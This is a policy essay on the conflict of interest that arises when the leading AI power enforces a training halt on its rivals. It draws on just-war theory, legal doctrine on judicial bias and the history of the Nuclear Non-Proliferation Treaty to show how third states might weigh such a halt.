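# Conflict of interest when the leading AI power enforces halts on its rivals

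## A safety enforcer with a stake in the outcome

A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) may one day stop other states from building more powerful systems, arguing that such systems would endanger everyone. A successful halt would also protect the leader's position. Governments without advanced AI would have to judge whether the halt was a safety measure, a move for dominance or some of each, while knowing less than the leader. They would face the same difficulty whether the United States or China was ahead.

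Suppose state L has the most capable AI in the world and its rival, state R, is six months behind. L announces that training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) above a certain size are too dangerous to allow, and that it will enforce this limit on R. It cuts off R's supply of advanced chips and warns that it will disrupt any large run it finds, by cyberattack or other means. Then it asks state T for support. T has no AI project near the most capable systems of the day, but it has ports, data centres and a vote in international bodies, and its backing would make the halt harder to evade. L has not said whether its own laboratories will keep to the limit. L tells T's officials that the danger is real, while R tells them it is a pretext.

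### Why anyone would want a halt, and what one consists of

A halt is a stop or cap on a state's frontier AI development, imposed through chip denial, sanctions, disruption or, as a last resort, force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write as advocates, since they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours a halt. In their account, an automated process sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine a modern model's behaviour, and nobody can read from those numbers what the model will do in a situation unlike its training. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks. They warn that a system that outdid humans at every mental task while pursuing the wrong goals could permanently push humanity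 aside. If AI systems took over AI research, reaching that level of ability might take months or a few years.

The likelihood of this is still a matter of opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI outperforms people at everything. Most respondents put the chance lower. AI progress has sped up since then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The fast growth means the danger may be closer than it was, and the difficulty of measurement means L will find it harder to show T where the danger begins.

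Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total is a rough measure of a run's scale). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is well below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. Because large runs need thousands of specialised chips, inspectors could enforce the limit by finding the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The proposal would also limit research, since better algorithms get more out of the same computation. These rules would be backed by export controls, sanctions and, "if needed", disruption of a project that does not stop.

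The United States and China would jointly run the plan proposed by Scher and colleagues, and both would stop. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead. T should keep in mind that L, by contrast, has taken up the same tools alone.

### Why the enforcer is likely to be the leader

Few states could do what L does, because it requires control over the supply of chips, intelligence services able to find a hidden data centre, and enough power to make a threat of disruption believable. A state that leads in AI is likely to have much of this already. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the AI computing power of the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which takes the figure from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

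The leader also has a reason to enforce a halt that does not depend on bad faith. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A leader that sincerely feared the technology would therefore see little use in stopping unless its rival stopped too. But a short lead would give an ambitious government just as good a reason to want the rival stopped, to protect its own lead. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", a remark that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports as an argument for racing.

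Analysts disagree about how much the leader would lose by being overtaken. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind could still deter an invasion. Karl Mueller argues that a government that believes its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it may strike first, even if no such power is technically possible. This applies to laggards as well as leaders, so R might try to sabotage L, and it too would probably cite safety. T would then have to ask of R most of what it now asks of L, though R is less able to enforce a limit openly and for long.

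### The conflict of interest

L has what professional ethics calls a conflict of interest. The US Institute of Medicine's 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* defined this as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or action about a primary one. For example, a doctor who runs a drug trial might own shares in the manufacturer. Her primary duty is to her patients and to an honest result. The shares are a secondary interest, and owning them is legal in itself. She has a conflict of interest even if she judges the drug fairly, because the shares create a risk that she will not.

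By claiming to act for everyone's safety, L takes on a primary duty to judge on others' behalf whether R's work is dangerous, where the limit should lie, and when to lift it. Its secondary interest is keeping its lead, which has commercial and military value. This interest could unduly influence each judgement, because each has an answer that suits L. L can find R's precautions inadequate, set the limit just below R's next run, and keep finding that the danger has not passed.

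The medical comparison is imperfect. A doctor's duty to her patients rests on her licence and their consent, whereas L appointed itself, and a state normally owes its first duty to its own citizens. L has a conflict of interest in the strict sense only because it claims to act for everyone's safety. Had it said only that it was stopping R for its own security, T would be dealing with a strong state pursuing its interests. The doctor can also remove her conflict by selling her shares or passing the trial to a colleague, but L cannot easily pass the enforcement to anyone, because hardly anyone else has the means. T should therefore expect to find the conflict even when L is entirely honest, and cannot yet infer anything about L's motive from it.

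### Three explanations and two errors

T has three explanations to weigh. L may be engaged in safety enforcement, halting R mainly to reduce a danger to everyone, including itself. It may be making a bid for hegemony, halting R mainly to gain or keep dominance and using the danger, real or not, as an excuse. Or its reasons may be mixed, which is probably most common among real governments. For example, L's scientists may support the halt because they fear the danger, while its generals welcome the advantage over R.

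A leading power can also combine the motives of safety and dominance as a deliberate policy. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and should therefore keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". On this view the lead is a means to safety. The reasoning makes sense if the rival really would not slow down. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead is far enough, none gave a clear answer. That is a serious gap, because a leader that wants a lead for safety's sake but cannot say how large a lead would be enough has reason to keep holding its rivals back for as long as one that simply wants to dominate them.

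T can go wrong by refusing a halt that was needed or by helping to entrench a dominant power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate several possible futures for both dangers. They give an internationally agreed halt a low risk of losing control of AI and a middling risk of bad "lock-in", meaning harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global tyranny. They rate both risks as high for an American national project to win unilateral control over the world's AI development. These are the judgements of two people who favour a halt, yet they still see some risk of lock-in from one. The worked case falls between the two futures, because R stops, as under an agreed halt, while L may race on, as a national project would.

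Whether the danger is real and whether L wants dominance are separate questions. The errors are therefore not alternatives, and L's sincerity does not settle whether T should agree. L could be right about the danger even if it seeks hegemony, or wrong even if it is sincere. A needed halt could also entrench L.

A little arithmetic shows what T has to estimate. Let *d* be the probability that R's project would lead to catastrophe unless stopped, and *D* the harm if it did. Let *h* be the probability that a successful halt would leave L in a position to dominate T, and *H* the harm of that. Leaving aside whatever L offers or threatens in return for T's answer, T does better to support the halt when

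*d* × *D* > *h* × *H*.

If T thinks catastrophe is ten times as bad as domination, it should support the halt even if domination is almost ten times as likely. This holds even if T's support raises the chance of a successful halt by only one percentage point, because having less influence reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion.

The formula has a weakness. L can make *D* as large as it likes by invoking human extinction, and T would then support any leader that did so, for almost any value of *d*. R can inflate *H* in the same way by invoking permanent tyranny. Comparing *D* with *H* therefore gives T little help. T has to look for evidence about *d* and *h*, and much of what L does, as opposed to what it says, is evidence about *h*.

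### Who leads in late 2026, and by how much

The United States leads in AI, and China is its only close rival. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That average has held up fairly well in 2026. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that on cyber tasks the best model whose weights anyone can download, China's GLM-5.3, matches the scores closed models had six to seven months earlier.

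Others see a much smaller gap. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quote the China specialist Samm Sacks, who calls it "narrow and fragile". El Financiero reports in *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost, and that China is ahead on some indicators. But British and American government testers found the same model significantly below the newest frontier systems on cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

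Much of the disagreement comes from which tests are used. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 3% gap in the autumn on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. By late November, the Artificial Analysis index, which averages a wide range of tests and had recently changed its method, scored the best American model at 65 and the best Chinese one at 47, about 28% lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives those scores and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as China loses access to rented chips. The testers' interests also affect the results. On tests that DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro looked level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI fixed its tests in advance and kept some of them unpublished, which counts in its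 favour, but it is also a US government agency measuring the US lead.

Six to nine months is a fair working figure for the gap between publicly released models, and the invented L and R are close to the real case. The true gap may be larger. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer, and estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods as they appear. If that is right, a leader could lengthen its lead without any halt by revealing less of its work.

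No government now enforces a general halt on its rivals, so T's question is partly about the future. American controls on chip exports slow China down but don't cap what it may train. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for super intelligence, is another name for AI). He and Xi Jinping did agree that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement did not appear in any written statement.

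Third states are already receiving milder requests. Days before the Trump-Xi summit, nine countries, including India, Singapore and Qatar, joined the United States in a declaration on securing AI supply chains and promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China objected to closed and exclusive groupings. When the wider initiative was launched a year earlier, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any one country. The nine countries had to weigh what the United States said about its purposes against what China said, though nobody asked them to help enforce a halt.

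An official in T who wants to assess the halt carefully can first decide whether to judge L's motive, the terms of the halt or its effects. The next step is to study the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept nuclear weapons while the others renounced them. It offers the longest record of unequal rules and of whether a double standard weakens compliance. The official can then identify what L has exempted, test L's reasons for the exemption, and ask how much any self-restraint by L proves. The remaining questions are who decides, who benefits and when the halt ends, followed by American policy and the 2026 dispute over slowing AI down.

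## What to judge: the motive, the terms or the effects

Officials in T could ask why L is halting R, whether they would accept the halt's terms from an enforcer whose motive they did not know, or who will hold what power once the halt is in place. The answers may conflict, because a leader can be sincere and still propose dangerous terms, or act out of self-interest and still leave everybody safer.

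### Right intention and mixed motives

Just-war theory, which sets moral conditions on the use of force, includes a condition on motive called right intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, a state meets this condition when it intends to achieve its just cause and is not using that cause as an excuse for some wrongful end. An older version of the entry gives a power grab as an example of the ulterior motives the condition rules out. Cutting off chips is not war, but L also threatens disruption and, like a state that claims to fight a just war, is coercing another state in the name of a good cause.

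Even an honest government would struggle to show that it met this condition. In *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness*, Jeangène Vilmer (2007) argues that even when states go to war to stop a massacre, their reasons are never purely humanitarian. They will not spend money and lives without some prospect of gain, and a government that ignored its own citizens' interests would be failing them. Many writers therefore ask only that the humanitarian motive come first. Jeangène Vilmer replies that outsiders cannot check this ranking when it matters and have only the state's word for it, though historians may be able to check it later from the archives.

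There may be no ranking of L's motives, because neither its scientists nor its generals might have been able to get the halt adopted alone. If so, the question of which motive was really L's has no answer. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made a similar point about the US Congress, which he called a "they", not an "it", in an article cited by *Intending war rightly* (2016).

Some defenders of intervention respond to this problem by separating intention from motive. In the Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*, a debate about the 2003 war, the philosopher Fernando Tesón describes a motive as a further goal that someone hopes to achieve by an act, beyond what they intend in doing it. L could intend to stop a dangerous training run and also hope that stopping it will preserve its lead. On Tesón's view, L might still be doing the right thing. The distinction helps T somewhat, because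 the design of a policy can be evidence of the intention behind it. A leader that intends only to remove a danger has no need to hold R back in harmless areas. But the distinction does not settle hard cases. Tesón used it to defend the invasion of Iraq, which Jeangène Vilmer says was not a humanitarian intervention.

Jeangène Vilmer would drop right intention as a separate requirement and ask whether the state's self-interest contradicts its declared goal. L's self-interest does not at first, because L has reason to stop R both to stay ahead and to avoid a catastrophe. The two aims conflict when L's own laboratories want to train something above the limit, or when R has made its work safe and asks to resume. T could learn a good deal about L's motive from how L behaves then, but T will probably have had to answer by then.

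Knowing the motive would not settle the matter either. The current Stanford entry suggests that right intention may be irrelevant, and that if it matters at all, it only counts against wars that lack it. Even a badly motivated war may be permissible if every alternative is worse. *Intending war rightly* defends right intention as a condition but redefines it, so that an intention is right only when the people it is supposed to help can endorse the motives behind it. On that view, L would have to give reasons that people in both T and R could accept, since a halt is supposed to protect them. T would then be close to asking about the terms.

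### A judge in its own case

Courts have a similar problem with judges, and they handle it mostly without examining motives. The principle is *nemo iudex in causa sua*, "no one should be judge in their own case". Bassett and Perschbacher (2014), in *Perceptions of Justice*, call it a premise of Anglo-American law that people repeat across the world. They add that judges are usually the first to rule on their own bias, although people are poor at judging their own conduct. L's confidence in its own fairness is therefore weak evidence that it is fair, even if the confidence is genuine.

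English judges applied the principle strictly in the King's Bench Division's *The King v. Sussex Justices* (1924). After a collision between two motorcycles, local magistrates convicted one of the riders, McCarthy, of dangerous driving and fined him £10. The clerk who went with them to their private room, in case they needed legal advice, was a partner in the firm suing McCarthy on behalf of the other rider. The magistrates swore that they had not consulted him and that he had said nothing about the case. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, believed them but still quashed the conviction, because the clerk's two positions were incompatible and justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

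Lord Hewart wanted nothing done that created "even a suspicion" of improper interference. Under that strict standard, R could discredit any enforcer simply by voicing suspicion. Later judges required more than suspicion. *Who is the “Fair-Minded and Informed Observer”?* (Atrill, 2003) traces the change from *R v Gough*, in which the House of Lords looked for a "real danger" of bias, to *Porter v Magill* (2001), in which it asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. In *Porter*, an auditor had found that a council's leaders caused a loss through wilful misconduct by selling council homes in marginal wards. The leaders objected to his conduct, but he refused to stand down, and the Lords ruled in his favour.

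Courts still use this test of apparent bias. According to the New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008), a digest of a later case, the observer is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious, and the court may consider a judge's own statement but need not take it at face value. A challenger need not allege actual bias. In a 2003 appeal published by BAILII, an online archive of judgments, the Lords considered only whether there was a real possibility of subconscious bias.

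L would be judging R's work with its own lead at stake, so a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of bias, whatever L says about its reasons. T can tell L this without accusing it of bad faith, which matters to a small state that needs L's goodwill. It should object early. The Sussex magistrates said that if McCarthy's solicitor had objected at the start, they would have adjourned and borrowed a clerk from a neighbouring district. Lord Hewart would have let the conviction stand if the defence had known of the connection and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal.

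T, unlike the magistrates, will struggle to find a substitute.

### Vermeule's objection

The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule thinks lawyers rely far too readily on *nemo iudex*, the principle that no one should judge their own case. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) calls it a misleading half-truth and denies that it is even a presumption with exceptions. American legislators set their own salaries and often draw the boundaries of their own districts. Federal judges decide lawsuits about judges' pay. Government agencies write rules, bring cases under them and decide those cases.

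Vermeule argues that some conflicts of interest are unavoidable. Somebody must have the last word, and whoever has it also rules on the limits of their own authority. If federal judges did not decide how far federal courts can overrule state courts, state judges would decide it, and they have a stake too. In other cases a neutral judge is possible, but the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Vermeule counts lost expertise among the drawbacks, because people with a stake in a subject have the most reason to learn about it. Delay can be another. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon rebels, even though a president might be in league with them, because a well-timed pardon could end a revolt while the legislature was still assembling. Vermeule concludes that a critic who identifies a conflict of interest must also show that it is avoidable and that avoiding it would do more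 good than harm.

L could use almost all of this. Only L's laboratories have worked with systems near the limit, so L knows the most about them. R has its own stake in the opposite answer. If R could finish the forbidden training run in six months, a neutral panel that took eight months to decide would be useless. These are good reasons for T not to reject the halt merely because L would enforce it.

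But L's unique abilities justify only part of the role it claims. It may be the only state that can find a hidden data centre and shut it down, but other states could still help set the limit, decide whether R has crossed it and determine when the halt is over. Police officers, for example, make arrests and leave the verdict to a court. These roles would be harder to separate for AI, because much of the evidence against R would come from L's intelligence services, which would not show anyone all of it. T could still insist on seeing enough to form its own view before closing a port to R's cargo.

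Vermeule's examples also come from inside a working constitution. The framers let Congress set its own pay partly because they expected voters to notice any abuse, and a president who pardoned himself could still be impeached. He advises rule designers to ask how much another precaution would add to those already in place. It would add a great deal in L's case, because people in R and T cannot vote L's leaders out and no foreign court can remove them. His method therefore supports stronger safeguards for L than for most of his examples.

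Under the "rule of necessity", American courts let judges with a stake in a case hear it if every possible judge would otherwise be disqualified. Vermeule is unconvinced, and suggests that perhaps such a case should not go ahead at all. Dropping the case would be tolerable in a dispute about judges' pay. But if nobody enforced the halt, R's run would continue, and whether T could tolerate that depends on *d*, the probability that R's project would end in catastrophe. T can refuse an interested enforcer if *d* is tiny, but if it is substantial, T has reason to accept one and look for what Vermeule calls substitute protections. For example, the framers let each house of Congress expel its own members but required a two-thirds vote, so that a bare majority could not purge its opponents. T could likewise leave enforcement to L and ask for a higher standard of proof before L acts.

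### How a sincere halt can end in dominance

Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1979 for its own security, as Jeangène Vilmer notes, and the invasion ended the Khmer Rouge's mass killings. Because of cases like this, he judges interventions mainly by their outcomes. But Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for ten years, so the invasion that saved many lives also put the country under Vietnam's control.

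A halt could have both effects even if L never wanted the second. Suppose L sincerely fears R's training run and stops it for two years, but continues its own work because it believes its laboratories are careful. If R was six months behind before the halt and L keeps up its old pace, R will be two and a half years behind when the halt ends. Meanwhile, T can buy the most advanced AI only from L, which can set the price and the conditions. L will also have built a system for tracking chips and learned where R's data centres are and how to disrupt them. If L stopped its own training too, the gap would grow less or not at all, but L would still have the tracking system and its knowledge of R's data centres.

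The leaders who made the decision will eventually leave office, and their successors would inherit everything built under the halt without necessarily sharing the fear that justified it. Political pressure can undermine even arrangements designed to be independent. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the head of an independent commission on electoral districts, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party. Vermeule uses the episode to show how politicians can undo a neutral body whose results they dislike. L's later leaders could discard a mere assurance even more easily.

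The same worry arises about companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Dario Amodei is sincere in calling for slower AI development, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and can be revised whenever they get in the company's way. David Chandler argues more broadly about states in *The Responsibility to Protect*, an essay on the case for intervention after the attacks of September 2001. He claims that the new principles reflected a new balance of power more than a change in morality. This does not show that any particular intervention was wrong, since a principle can serve the strong and still be right. But it does give T a reason to work out what L would gain before accepting a principle that L proposes.

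However, effects are hard to judge in advance. Jeangène Vilmer admits that assessments of outcomes are least reliable before an intervention, when they would be most useful. The current Stanford entry says that the aftermath of a war must be tolerable for the war to be justified, but does not specify how far ahead one has to look. T should expect to make no more than a rough estimate of *h*, the probability that a successful halt would leave L able to dominate T.

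### Why T should start with the terms

T can examine the terms before it commits, and L can change them if T objects, but T cannot negotiate over L's motives. Officials who disagree about L's character can also still agree on a clause. Karpf observes that readers who already trust Amodei see responsible leadership in his essay, while those who distrust him see salesmanship. Members of T's cabinet would probably also judge L's sincerity by how much they already trusted L.

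We can judge the terms without knowing the motive by swapping the names and asking whether T would accept the same terms if R were ahead and L were being stopped. Vermeule quotes Thomas Hobbes on the fairness of letting a party judge its own case: "if one be admitted to be judge, the other is to be admitted also". L can answer that only it has the means to enforce a halt. That is a reason for L to do the enforcing, but not for exempting its own laboratories from the limit.

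In the worked case, L still has not said whether the limit binds its own laboratories, who decides whether R has broken it, or when it ends. T should ask about these terms before it considers L's motives. It should then estimate the effects of a successful halt to decide how much to demand. T can accept loose terms if the halt would give L little new power, but it may have to refuse even well-drafted terms if the halt would leave it dependent on L for decades.

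Judging the terms is not enough, because a state strong enough to enforce a halt alone may also be strong enough to break its promises, and no text covers every case. Suppose R trains many models just below the limit and links them into one powerful system, which the rules do not mention. A leader that mainly fears the technology would probably treat this as a breach and stop its own laboratories from doing the same, while one that mainly wants dominance would forbid R to do it and copy the method. To predict which is more likely, T has to judge L's motive, and the best evidence is anything L has already given up that a state seeking dominance would have kept.

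## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the nuclear powers, and the dispute over it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest precedent for a halt that exempts the states enforcing it. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It now has 191 parties, and all but five have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty is a milder case than L stopping R against R's will, because states joined it by choice, but its members have still argued about its fairness for more than half a century.

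### The terms

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Article IX). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. The cut-off fell 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no other state could still qualify. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

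The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other parties promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether they are keeping that promise through inspection and accounting, known as safeguards. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

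| Promise | Who makes it | Deadline | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to transfer weapons or help others make them (Article I) | Nuclear-weapon states | Binding at once | None |
| Not to make or acquire weapons (Article II) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Binding at once | IAEA safeguards |
| To accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material (Article III) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Talks within 180 days of the treaty's start, agreement in force within 18 months after that | IAEA safeguards |
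| To share peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) | All parties able to do so | None | None |
| To negotiate on the arms race and disarmament (Article VI) | All parties | None | None |

A non-nuclear-weapon state that joined at the start had about two years to admit inspectors. Article VI comes closest to setting a deadline with the phrase "at an early date", which applies to ending the arms race, not to disarmament.

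Members who disliked these terms had few ways to change them. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto any amendment. A majority of members can call a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working, and any state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Members were also due to vote after 25 years on whether to extend the treaty, which gave the non-nuclear majority some leverage.

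### How the bargain was made

The UN General Assembly had asked for a more even-handed treaty in November 1965, when it adopted Resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1965). *NPT@50*, a study from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, summarises the resolution's five principles. The treaty was to have no loopholes, balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers, be a step towards disarmament, work in practice, and leave states free to make regional treaties.

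The United States and the Soviet Union then spent about a year negotiating with each other and their allies. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to an 18-nation committee in Geneva. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as an intention, and did not yet include an article on inspection.

India's negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, replied a month later in a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He argued that new nuclear powers appear because the existing ones keep building weapons, so a treaty that stopped only the newcomers would leave the cause in place. He wanted every state to stop making nuclear weapons. The draft treaty prohibited most states from having them but only expressed the hope that the others would disarm, and Trivedi saw no balance "between a platitude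 on the one hand and a prohibition on the other".

He proposed that the committee write one inspection rule for every state, delete the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" if they appeared, and make the rule as strict as the nuclear powers would accept for themselves. If anyone deserved suspicion, he added, it was the states that already had the weapons. Romania, a Soviet ally, also demanded equal inspection and warned that without disarmament measures the treaty would make the division of the world legal. Romania had its own reasons to dislike inspectors, either then or later. According to an essay in Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, the IAEA discovered in the 1990s that Romania had secretly extracted plutonium.

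The critics did win a concession in Article VI. Trivedi would have preferred the treaty to include a disarmament programme, but he recognised that the nuclear powers would refuse, so he suggested a separate article affirming their resolve to disarm. Article VI is roughly what he suggested. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to four. A list published by the IAEA shows Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voting against and 21 states abstaining, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France.

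India's private reasons for staying out of the treaty were less principled than its public ones. Government papers from April 1968, which IDSA examined, show that India had already decided not to sign. The Indian ambassador M. A. Husain thought it would be hard to justify putting disarmament measures into a treaty about the spread of weapons, but he advised colleagues to keep arguing for them because the argument justified staying out. Senior officials told the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament clauses and then call them insufficient. India also claimed a right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as engineering. Husain admitted in his own note, *NPT and Security Assurances*, that the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable". China had tested a bomb in 1964, and India wanted to keep the option of building one.

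T should expect R's complaints about fairness to be just as convenient for R, but that is no reason to ignore them. Trivedi described the inspection and disarmament articles correctly, whatever his government was planning, and anyone can check this by comparing the two.

### Inspections the nuclear powers volunteered for

All five nuclear-weapon states later let inspectors into some of their civilian facilities. Under these voluntary offer agreements, the IAEA explains, a state gives the agency a list of facilities and the agency applies safeguards at some of them. The American agreement, signed in 1977, covers every facility in the country except those with "direct national security significance", and the United States can remove a facility from the list at any time. Britain can also withdraw sites or material for national security reasons, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement* by ONR,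 the British nuclear regulator.

The governments made these offers mainly because other states feared that inspection would burden their nuclear industries while American and British companies escaped it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the purpose as demonstrating that safeguards would not put other countries' facilities at an economic disadvantage. The preamble of the agreement, in a copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, also presents the offer as a way to encourage states to join the treaty.

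The same thing happened when the IAEA drew up stricter rules in the 1990s, after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Many non-nuclear-weapon states urged the United States, the rules' strongest proponent, to accept them too. It agreed, with an exception that an American government analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, calls a National Security Exclusion.

This was a real concession, since it cost money and exposed American companies to the same paperwork as their competitors. But inspectors in Japan check that no material is going into weapons, and inspectors in the United States cannot check this, because the United States is allowed to make weapons and has excluded the places where it does so. L could make T a similar offer by opening its commercial data centres to inspection and keeping its military ones closed. T would then know that L's companies bore the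 same burdens as R's, but not whether L was keeping to the limit.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). Indian diplomats had used a phrase similar to the title in the 1960s, when the United States offered to sell peaceful nuclear explosions to countries it wanted to keep from developing their own. Singh applied it to the whole non-proliferation system. He asked why nuclear deterrence would not work for India if it works for Western countries.

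Singh distinguished states by whether they had nuclear protection, not only by whether they had the bomb. Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons of their own, but they are under American protection. Singh drew a zone of protected states from Vancouver to Vladivostok, added Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and concluded that only Africa and southern Asia were left outside. On this view, some of the treaty's most loyal members enjoy the kind of security they ask others to renounce. He also accused China of violating the treaty by helping Pakistan build its bomb, and complained that a nuclear power that does this suffers no penalty.

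Indian critics of the bomb did not accept that this justified the tests. One argued in Himal, a South Asian magazine, that relations with China had been improving and that India was more secure before May 1998 than it had been ten years earlier. India was also adopting nuclear deterrence, which it had long called "abhorrent". Pakistan conducted its own tests within weeks. Singh's reasoning would entitle Pakistan and every other state that felt unprotected to test, and a world of 50 nuclear powers would be more equal but more dangerous. The word "apartheid" is also misleading. The South African government forced apartheid on people who had no vote, whereas India refused to sign the treaty and, as Singh pointed out, broke no treaty obligation by testing.

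Other critics wanted to make the rules equal by banning the weapons for everyone. In 2017 more than 120 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces the treaty to the unfulfilled promise in Article VI. The treaty gives no group of members special privileges, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. T may face the same choice over AI, between fair terms that the leader ignores and unequal terms that it will enforce.

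### The case for the treaty

Five states had openly tested the bomb by 1968, and the treaty's supporters argue that leaving them out of the text would not have disarmed them. Members of the committee had already made this argument to Trivedi and told him to be realistic. He answered that it was equally unrealistic to expect threatened countries to welcome a treaty that bound only them. Most of those countries joined anyway, which suggests that they saw some benefit in it.

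The treaty benefited states without nuclear weapons by protecting them from one another. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defense secretary had just given him a list of eight likely candidates: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India, Israel and South Africa did eventually build weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The other four never built any. Today there are nine nuclear-armed states. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it, and that the treaty helped them show their neighbours that they had done so. Argentina benefits if Brazil has no bomb, however many the United States has.

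It is hard to say how much of this the treaty itself achieved. Robichaud compares it in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". He also credits American and Soviet protection of allies, export controls, sanctions, the threat of force and a growing sense that respectable states do not build the bomb. Several of these depended on the power of the states that the treaty exempted. This complicates the critics' case, because a more equal arrangement might have had weaker enforcement.

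Defenders also read Article VI narrowly, as binding all parties to negotiate but not to finish by a set date. They argue that because the drafters wrote two deadlines into Article III, they must have left one out of Article VI deliberately, and that the non-nuclear states signed it in that form. This seems right about what the parties agreed, but it also confirms Trivedi's complaint, because the nuclear powers took care to set deadlines only for the other side's duties. Defenders can still point to results, since the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended, and the world total is now around 12,000.

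### Promises made to keep the treaty alive

When the treaty's 25-year term expired in 1995, the parties extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear majority could instead have extended it for a fixed period and made another extension depend on progress towards disarmament. In return for the indefinite extension, the nuclear-weapon states agreed to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and to support a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

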